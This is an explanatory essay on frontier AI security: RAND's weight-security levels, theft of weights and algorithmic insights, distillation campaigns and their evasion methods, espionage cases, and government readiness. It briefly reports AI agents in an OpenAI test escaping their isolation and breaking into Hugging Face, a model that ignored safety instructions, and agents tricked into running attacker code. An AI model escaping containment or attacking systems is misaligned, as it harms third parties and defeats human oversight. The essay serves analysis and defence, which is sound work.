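# Frontier AI security and institutional readiness: the case for strengthening companies' defences and governments' capacity now

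## The argument and where it comes from

Frontier AI security is the work of protecting the most advanced AI systems from theft, tampering and escape. Institutional readiness is the ability of governments, and the bodies that test AI for them, to know what these systems can do and to act when one fails. Many researchers, former officials and AI companies now treat the two as one problem because they think both are weak and will take a long time to repair.

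Hardly anyone sets the whole argument out in order, but the same parts recur from author to author:

1. The theft, misuse or loss of control of a frontier model could do grave harm.
2. The defences that companies have today would not stop a capable state.
3. Governments cannot yet see, judge or respond to these systems well enough.
4. Defences and institutions take years to build.
5. Companies will not do enough unprompted.

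Therefore companies and governments should invest in both now.

The case for acting now rests on how long defences take to build. A company that needs several years to secure its systems has to start while the danger is still a forecast, whereas it could wait for clear signs of danger if the work took a week. The case for government action rests largely on the claim that companies won't protect themselves well enough for their own reasons, since if they did, they would need neither a law nor a subsidy. Most versions of the argument also need a premise that the list leaves out, that early investment is worth its cost even if the danger comes late or never.

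A reader can accept some of the premises without accepting the others. For example, someone can doubt that a foreign state will steal a model and still think governments are unprepared for an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

### Models, weights, security and safety

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most capable models at the time of its development. A frontier model of 2024 is therefore an ordinary one two years later. A frontier company, or lab, trains such models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

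Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its work well. The weights are stored in a file that takes up terabytes, and anyone who copies it and has enough computing power can run the model. Training costs far more than running the model afterwards. RAND cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, against an estimate of less than half a cent for every thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) that a trained model processes. RAND concentrated on the weights partly because of this difference and partly because they are easier to guard than the rest. Many people need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorise it, which is impossible with terabytes of weights. RAND's study excluded models whose developers publish the weights, because there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that everybody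 can download.

In this debate, security means keeping attackers out and AI systems contained. Safety means how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a biological weapon and whether it interferes with other people's computers.

A pharmacy illustrates how safety and security are connected. Safety is the pharmacist turning away a customer who has no prescription, and security is the lock on the storeroom. The pharmacist's good judgement cannot stop a burglar who empties the storeroom at night. If she starts taking pills herself, the same lock, with a record of who opened it, limits the damage. Similarly, the refusals and monitoring that a developer builds around a model do not constrain a thief who runs the weights on his own machines, and the defences that keep a thief out can also contain a model that has started to misbehave.

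They can also hinder each other. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns that state-proof security would slow safety research a lot, along with capabilities research, presumably because safety researchers need much the same access to the weights as everyone else.

### How the argument grew

RAND's report of May 2024 is the usual starting point for the argument and contains three of its five premises. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier companies and six government specialists in information security. They catalogued ways to steal model weights and defined a five-level scale of protection. They concluded that defending a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers was not feasible at the time. They thought the measures needed to change this might take about five years, and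 were unsure whether anyone would adopt them without being asked.

In the same report, RAND thought that most of its urgent recommendations, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people access them, were feasible within about a year. Later versions of the argument tend to drop this qualification. The long lead time applies to stopping the most capable states, not to security in general. RAND also left open how far particular models need securing, if at all. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the report, told VentureBeat (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*) that the concern was less about existing models than about future ones, which could plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years.

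A few days later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, named China as the thief in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected theft to matter by about 2027, when he thought artificial general intelligence (AI that does knowledge work at a human level or above) was a real possibility. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he called for protecting both model weights and algorithmic insights, meaning the methods behind the next generation of models. He thought weights would matter most later on, and granted that stealing GPT-4 would do little for Beijing. The algorithmic insights needed protection at once, he argued, because the companies were already working them out.

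Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just before such models began to improve their successors rapidly. The thief could then start the same process at home, and the United States would lose its lead and the time it needed to make the systems safe. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but one or two months would leave none. In his argument, safety therefore depended on security, and the security work could not wait. A company that had such a model but was still years from good security would have to either press on and let China steal the model, or stop and risk losing the lead.

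He argued that companies would not fix this themselves. If strict security slows research by 10 per cent, it may ruin a firm whose competitors do not adopt it, but a country whose firms all accept it keeps its secrets and nine tenths of its speed. He also argued that only a government could do the job in full, because only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the knowledge of its own spies. His evidence for this is thin, since he relied on an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a private crash programme China would probably still get the weights if it made them its first priority.

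Much of the essay also depends on its dates. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the claim of imminent general intelligence rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders have almost no way to check the forecast because successful espionage stays hidden. His points about competition and building time would still hold if general intelligence arrived later, but his case for a crash programme depends more on the early date.

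The essay was still influential. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists to study how a secure national AI project might work, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for AI from Silicon Valley into the mainstream.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) broadened the argument to cover three threats (rival states, rogue actors and AI systems that nobody controls) and proposed deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness in response. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper is best known for its argument about deterrence, which concerns a state that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly every mental task. That state might lose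 control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate to its rivals. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and the paper argues that this is relatively easy, since they can hack a training run or, at the extreme, strike the data centre. A state that expects sabotage should not attempt the race. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

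Hendrycks and colleagues both support and complicate the security argument. Under nonproliferation, they ask states to prioritise protecting weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. Between great powers, however, their deterrent works only while each side's projects stay open to disruption, and they want data centres to be more transparent. A company that secured itself against every hostile state would seem to weaken that deterrent, though a company might guard its weights closely against theft while its power supply stayed easy to cut. They also distinguish the problems in information security that engineers can fix, such as known holes, from those with no finished solution, such as catching insiders or keeping security from strangling productive work.

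Parts of the argument entered American policy in July 2025 with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The plan recommended that agencies help developers defend themselves against hackers and insiders, that the government build high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, and that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It gave the argument official backing more than new reasoning, and came from an administration that otherwise wanted fewer rules for AI.

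The Institute for Progress (IFP) supplied the missing premise about cost when it published a proposal for a national AI security sprint, written by people who had helped write the RAND report. They asked the United States to develop the tools for the highest level of protection now and decide later whether to use them. They call this "optionality", and they argue that having the tools does not in itself slow anyone down. The group behind *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, some 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and government, has set the target that a company should be able to switch on that protection within three to six months of choosing to. Someone who doubts the forecasts can accept this more easily than Aschenbrenner's crash programme. But IFP's full plan is expensive for something that may never be used, since it includes secure data centres costing tens of billions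 of dollars.

Until the summer of 2026, the case was mostly about things that might happen. That summer, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* includes the company's short account of the incident. RAND and Aschenbrenner had mainly considered thieves breaking in, rather than a developer's own system getting out. The incident is therefore evidence about containment and about how companies and governments respond, but it provides little evidence about espionage.

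The heads of the companies had begun asking for public action before the incident became known. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* with Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. He wanted the government to require tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a stronger CAISI and a government-wide resilience plan. These proposals give full weight to the third premise, which concerns the state's own ability to see and judge. RAND had put government measures outside its scope, and Aschenbrenner had wanted the government to act mainly as a guard.

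The requests grew more urgent after the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that protection can keep up. He cited the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons, and he wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company and better protection against model theft (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In October OpenAI urged governments to "act urgently" and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. On 30 November Amodei published principles for legislation and warned that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

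The companies added testimony for the fifth premise. OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, described its pause in training and evaluation that September as having come "at a real competitive cost" and asked for shared standards, so that the more careful firm does not fall behind. The companies are well placed to know about competitive pressure, but they also have a stake in the matter, because a leading firm gains more from a rule that binds its rivals than from restraint it practises alone. The New Indian Express, in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, cites the economist George Stigler's view that industries generally acquire their own regulation. The companies' conduct is also mixed evidence, since OpenAI did pause. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the fit between a model's aims and its developers' intentions),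 according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. No law required either step, so the premise depends on whether such voluntary steps are enough.

### Who disagrees with whom

Four camps have formed around the case, and some people belong to more than one. Those who want action at once, such as Aschenbrenner, argue that building takes too long to wait for proof. A more cautious camp would match the spending to the evidence, a view that fits Kannegieter's call to scrutinise the forecasts. A third camp wants to slow development first. It ranges from Amodei, who rejects a full stop, to Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". The fourth is wary of secrecy and central power. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes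 more likely, and Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials already make these decisions without answering to the public.

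## What a thief would gain from a frontier AI company

The argument's first premise is that the theft of a frontier model could do grave harm. The amount of harm depends on what the thief takes. He can copy the weights or learn the algorithmic insights the company used to make them. He can also distil the model without breaking in, by asking it millions of questions and training his own model on the answers. In every case he needs computing power.

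### Weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its capabilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, as Helen Toner explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She added that the thief can modify the model and build on it. For example, the thief could train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

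However, the company would keep improving its models after the theft, and the thief would not get those improvements. The stolen weights reveal some of the methods used to make them, but the thief would still lack the people who will build the next model.

The thief also needs chips. One copy of a model runs on fairly modest equipment, but a service for millions of users, or thousands of AI agents working at once, needs data centres. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies get round part of this shortage by renting chips abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. A thief could presumably rent servers in the same way, so a chip shortage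 limits how many copies he can run more than whether he can run the model at all.

### Algorithmic insights

An algorithmic insight may be a design for the model, a recipe for training it, a technique for improving it after training or a way to run it faster. Writing one down can take anything from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code.

In July 2026, RAND extended its earlier work on weights to these insights in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Stolen weights give a thief a capability he can use at once, whereas a stolen insight helps him build one model after another. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A rival who learned the technique before its inventors published it would not have gained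 a model to run, but he could have made every model he built afterwards more useful.

He would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train those models. An insight is therefore worth a lot to a large Chinese AI company and very little to a terrorist group, unless the group can sell it. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A follower with chips who stole eight months' worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with about half the computing power. Some insights lose their value within weeks, though, because the field moves on or somebody else has the same idea.

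Insights are also harder to guard than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of obtaining insights, in nine categories, and many involve people rather than computers. An employee may reveal an insight in a conference talk or leave it on a screen that a visitor can see. Participants in the study thought that even an insight as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through a chat at a party. They rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

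The study sets out five insight security levels, separate from the five levels for weights that the next section explains. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice. At level 3, a company classifies its information, divides its networks and runs a programme against insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 would change how researchers live and work, with isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on travel and communication. The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know any complete secret, and those who know one are not automatically told the others. This is awkward for a research company, where people get ideas by hearing about each other's work.

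The levels come from a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, and from a literature search. They are informed judgements about what would work, and nobody has tested them against real spies. RAND also declined to estimate how much damage any particular theft would do, or to say which insights a company should protect. The study is therefore only weak evidence that leaked insights do grave harm, though it is good evidence that they leak easily.

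### Outputs and distillation

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong model, records the answers and uses them to train another model. The practice is common and often legitimate. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Flash models this way from its larger Gemini models. Distillation becomes contentious when a company distils a competitor's model in breach of the terms of use, often through accounts that hide who is asking.

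Someone who copies a model through distillation gets less than a thief who takes the weights. According to Toner, distillation cannot reproduce a whole model because it only helps with some stages of training. The copier still needs their own base model, engineers and chips, but can shorten or skip work that the first company paid for. The resulting models also sell. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes American companies increasingly choosing cheaper alternatives such as Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

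In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the most detailed accusation so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024, and they list which models each company used. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

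The agencies also describe how the companies avoided detection. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through a grey market of intermediaries, called "transfer stations", which hid the country of origin. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), some of the prompts asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Developers often hide that reasoning, which is valuable for training.

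There is fairly good evidence that large-scale copying took place. When Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI in January 2025 for its evidence against DeepSeek, the company declined to give details. By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation campaigns against their models. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as Just Security recounts. Companies look for accounts that run day and night without breaks, and for new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These patterns show large-scale automated use, but the companies themselves decide what counts as distillation, and they have a commercial interest in that decision.

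The agencies have less evidence for their larger claim, that distillation is "the core" of how the six companies develop AI. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which reflect how hard the companies tried rather than how much they gained. Toner accepts that the evidence of distillation is strong, but she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese companies keep up. She credits their scientists with real innovation.

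Some of the agencies' dates do not fit either. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have confused the original models with later versions, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the details.

The agencies are more careful about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that the government could have known about the campaigns without directing them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as an extension of earlier accusations of intellectual property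 theft, and expects it to lead to sanctions on models and algorithms. Companies outside China also distil their competitors' models. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

A company could secure its weights perfectly and still lose capability this way, because it sells the model's answers. The defences also differ from those that protect weights. The agencies suggest that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

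### What thieves are known to have taken

The best-proven case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under America's Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors said he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he founded. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he copied material into a note-taking app and turned the notes into PDFs. He also had a colleague scan his badge so that he seemed to be in the office, the article said. Much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips and the data centres that use them. Chip designs are of limited use without access to an advanced factory, and TSMC of Taiwan owns nearly all of those.

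The evidence for two other thefts comes from reporting rather than a trial. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thought much of the data could probably help train advanced models.

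Prosecutors have proven much less in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer OpenAI dismissed on the day of his arrest in October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) said in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* that staff had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. He is accused of intercepting conversations, not of espionage or stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors later said that his computer held dozens of recordings from OpenAI, many involving "what may be trade secrets", and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox (Engadget, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also pointed to his contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, but left open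 whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both (The Standard, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*).

He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, after his lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. If the allegations are true, the case fits RAND's point about insights well, because the alleged tool was a small recorder in a room where executives discussed research. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in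 company offices*.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of frontier weights. Toner's testimony lists known thefts of hardware designs, algorithmic secrets and training data, but not of weights. These cases therefore do not establish that a state already has stolen weights, though one could, since the company might never have noticed the theft.

### Does a lead of a few months matter?

The best objection to the premise is that rivals are close behind. If a Chinese company will soon build an equally good model itself, it would gain little from stealing one, so expensive defences would protect little.

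Estimates put the American lead over China at less than a year. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so models that anybody can download should lag by about as much.

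The lag in test scores, though, covers only models that outsiders can test, and the companies also have unreleased models. A thief inside a company could take one of those and gain more than the public lag suggests. Test scores may also overstate the ability of a model that has learned to imitate a better one's answers. When Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of industrial-scale distillation, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) paraphrased him as describing models that only "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

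More importantly, the short lag may be partly a result of copying. Researchers estimate that on computing power alone China should be about 13 months behind, according to 80,000 Hours, which also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap. RAND's figures for the growth of computing power give a similar result. Each year, larger training runs multiply the computing power behind frontier models by about five, and better methods multiply its effect by about three, for a combined factor of 15. A country with one sixteenth of the computing power and equally good methods would then be about a year behind. This estimate is rough, because a country's total computing power is not the same as the size of its largest training run. Distillation also need not explain the whole difference between 13 months and six and a half, since talent and published research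 help too. But if copying explains even part of it, the short lag does not show that copying is unimportant.

An example with invented numbers shows when a theft would matter. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, meaning that it will need four months to build what the leader has today. If it steals the leader's weights once, it catches up that day, but a month later it is one month behind because the leader has moved on. After four months, the follower's own programme produces a model as good as the stolen one, and it is four months behind again. The theft gave it early use of one model but no lasting gain, so the objection is largely right in this case.

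A thief who steals from the leading company every two months is never more than two months behind it, and on average only one. He cannot overtake the company this way, and he depends on it not finding the security hole he uses. Once it does, he gradually falls back to four months behind, provided he has kept his own programme going.

Now suppose the newest model is so good at AI research that it triples the pace of whoever has it. Without a theft, the follower needs four months to build such a model, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as used to take twelve. If the follower steals the model on the first day, both speed up together and the follower stays only four months' worth of progress behind. A single theft gives the follower a lasting gain of eight months' worth of progress. Aschenbrenner feared this case most.

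The follower's shortage of chips makes a big difference here, because it limits how many copies of the stolen model and how many experiments he can run. If the model makes his research only 1.5 times as fast, instead of three times as fast, the theft gains him two extra months of progress in the first four months, and the leader still pulls away. Limits on chips therefore reduce what a thief can do with the weights, even if they don't prevent the theft.

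The example also shows a weakness in measuring the lag in months. If the follower steals nothing and later gets the same tripled pace from his own model, he still reaches every level four months after the leader, but each of those months now contains three times as much progress. The difference in what the models can do, and with it what a thief would gain, can therefore grow even while the lag stays short and steady.

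Another reason to fear theft is that a stolen model comes without its developer's safeguards. This matters less if the thief is a rival company, which would soon have a model of its own and could leave the safeguards off that one too. Some models from companies behind the frontier already look poorly guarded. Mint reports research by the security firm Irregular in which a model from Z.AI carried out complex cyberattacks in controlled simulations and repeatedly ignored safety instructions in other tests. Once such a model is free to download, criminals and terrorists can use it without stealing anything, which is one of the issues in the debate about open weights.

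A theft means an unguarded copy exists sooner, which matters if somebody would have used the extra months to prepare. Anthropic, for instance, gives its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. If they can find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers have anything as good, six months is a valuable lead, and a theft on the first day would take it away. The theft matters less if nobody uses the time, because they would have been just as unprepared for the danger when it arrived later.

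## Security levels and where the companies stand

The argument's second premise is that companies' current defences would not stop a capable state. People who discuss it usually rely on the five-level scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that started the debate. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third level. How bad that is depends on which attackers the third level is meant to stop and how reliable the scale is.

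### Five classes of attacker

RAND first sorted attackers' operations into five classes according to how many people work on one operation, for how long, with how much money, and with what equipment and access at the outset. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. Each security level should thwart the attacker class with the same number, and it includes all the measures of the levels below.

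| Level | Attacker it should thwart | Resources for one operation | Typical measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption of the weights, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal hacking infrastructure | Storage of weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews, regular staff training |
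| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money and skill but significant access | Access for fewer people, software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, a state's infrastructure and legal cover | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, hardware that shields the weights while the model runs, a ban on unauthorised devices, four layers |
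| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public's, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers, eight layers |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from class 1 to class 2 and from class 3 to class 4, but a hundredfold from class 2 to class 3 and from class 4 to class 5. A company at SL3 is two levels short of SL5, and the attacker it would face at SL5 can spend a thousand times as much as the one at SL3.

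Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year comes to $100,000 each, which would pay for little beyond salaries. This is enough for a state because the agency already owns most of what it needs, such as interception equipment and a stock of software flaws that nobody else has found. It can reuse these, so one more operation costs much less than building the capability did. RAND thinks the most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year.

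### From attackers to measures

RAND next listed 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. Fifteen are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing somebody's login, or breaking or bypassing access controls. Five are specific to AI, including distillation. The other 18 involve physical access, suppliers, people whom an attacker bribes, blackmails or plants, or eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 in the real world, though not necessarily against AI companies.

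Experts then scored how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection, and they counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if he didn't reach them. A defence is generally introduced at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it guards against.

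For example, bribing an employee scored 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 for crime syndicates, so an insider-threat programme first appears at SL3. Getting a spy hired as an ordinary employee scored 1 for everyone below a state agency, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Defences against planted employees therefore belong mainly at SL4 and above.

Each score is a rough centre of the opinions RAND heard, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Nevo and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for how many methods only states can use, with about a dozen in their summary, eight in their main text and at least nine in their table.

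The scores also date from 2024. Distillation got 2 out of 5 for a standard state operation, and two years later American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. The low score may partly reflect that distillation produces an incomplete copy. The experts also warned that they were very unsure about all attacks specific to AI.

Dan Lahav, a co-author of the report, is the chief executive of Irregular, an AI security firm that presumably benefits when companies aim for higher levels. But RAND also interviewed senior people from frontier companies, who would have to pay for the measures and work under them, and it did not say which level any company should reach.

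The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed only over details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could even seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states. The second premise depends on this dispute, because if the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, a company close to SL3 is also close to being safe from China.

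RAND gives reasons to think the optimists underestimate states. State hackers usually stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Someone who judges only from published cases will therefore think states are less capable than they are. But outsiders can't check what those experts know, so part of the case for SL4 and SL5 depends on trusting people with access to secrets.

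### What a level leaves out

A security level applies to a system that holds model weights, and a company may have several such systems. RAND considered five settings: training, research, use inside the company, use by the public over the internet, and installation on a customer's own machines. If a company protects its training cluster to SL4 but keeps a copy of the same weights on a research server at SL2, a thief will target the research server. A statement like "OpenAI is at SL3" is therefore informative only if it describes the least secure system that holds the weights.

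RAND defines a security level by its result, which is that a certain attacker fails. Its list of measures for each level is an estimate of the minimum needed to get that result. RAND calls these lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and no body awards the levels. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still be open to a syndicate because it carried one out badly. Another could miss a measure but keep the syndicate out by other means. Two people who disagree about a company's level may therefore agree on all the facts, with one judging by the list and the other by the result.

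The definitions are also hedged. SL4 means that a system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading state agencies, and SL5 means only that someone could plausibly claim the same about their top-priority operations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system at SL4 stops 95 per cent of standard state operations, and that 20 of them target it over several years. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent, so a company could meet SL4 and still have its weights stolen.

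A security level describes how hard the weights are to steal, not how the model behaves. A model in a completely isolated data centre could still give its authorised users dangerous instructions. RAND's levels also leave out sabotage, such as tampering with the training data so that a model later misbehaves.

### A weak supplier, a frightened employee and an AI agent

A company that has all the SL3 measures in its own buildings but uses a software supplier at SL1 is not at SL3 by RAND's list, because that level requires suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself. RAND applies this requirement even to the air conditioning. In practice, the damage from a breached supplier depends on what that supplier can reach. Someone who breaks into the firm that updates the software on the weight servers is much closer to the weights than someone who breaks into the caterer. Attacks through a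 company's services and equipment are a real possibility, scoring 4 out of 5 for syndicates and 5 for states.

A serious breach can start with a trivial weakness. The break-in at LastPass, which stores its customers' passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

In a more recent example, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that people testing Anthropic's security had got into its Slack, the messaging service its staff use, through the vulnerabilities of third parties. He is a commentator and gives no technical details, so the account is thin. Even if it is right, it is weak evidence about the security of the weights, which a company is unlikely to keep in a chat service. It is more worrying for algorithmic insights, since researchers explain their ideas to each other in chat. Under Brass-Gershovich and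 colleagues' scheme, a company can protect the two differently, choosing level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

A foreign intelligence service could contact an engineer who has a clean record and legitimate access to the weights, and threaten her parents, who live in its country. SL3 should stop insiders, but the insider RAND had in mind at that level has less money and skill than a crime syndicate. This engineer would have a state's tools and instructions and plenty of time, so her case fits class 4 or 5 better.

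Screening when she was hired would not have caught her, because she had nothing to hide. Some SL3 measures would still get in her way. She can use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying, and a colleague has to approve anything sensitive. The intelligence service would have to pressure the colleague too or find a flaw in the software, and a capable state might manage either. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and a stronger insider-threat programme. SL5 adds supervision of everyone with access, as well as personal protection for those who handle sensitive material, which might have helped the engineer before she gave in.

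Companies can leave attackers fewer employees to threaten by giving fewer people access to model weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable because researchers use the weights in their daily work.

An AI agent with an employee's permissions fits the scale less well, because RAND wrote much of it with people in mind. Some controls carry over, since an agent can work through the same copy-resistant software and the company can require a human to approve its actions. An agent that inherits all its user's permissions probably violates the SL1 rule of giving each account only the access its task requires. Measures designed for human staff are of little use, since nobody can run a background check on an agent or deter it with the threat of prison. Approval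 by a second party also loses much of its value if the second party is another copy of the same model.

The agent may cause harm by itself, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face during testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*), or because an outsider has tricked it. RAND's experts thought that tricking a model into running an attacker's code was the only AI-specific method that even an amateur might manage. An attacker who succeeds gets an employee's access without having to bribe or threaten anyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal a secret to an employee who was not meant to know it.

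Agents could also move attackers up the scale. RAND defines class 3 attacks as comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals over several months. If agents come to do such work cheaply, a hobbyist who rents them belongs in class 3, regardless of what he spent. SL1 would still stop unaided amateurs, but there would be fewer of them, and companies would need SL3 against people whom SL1 used to stop.

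### The evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic

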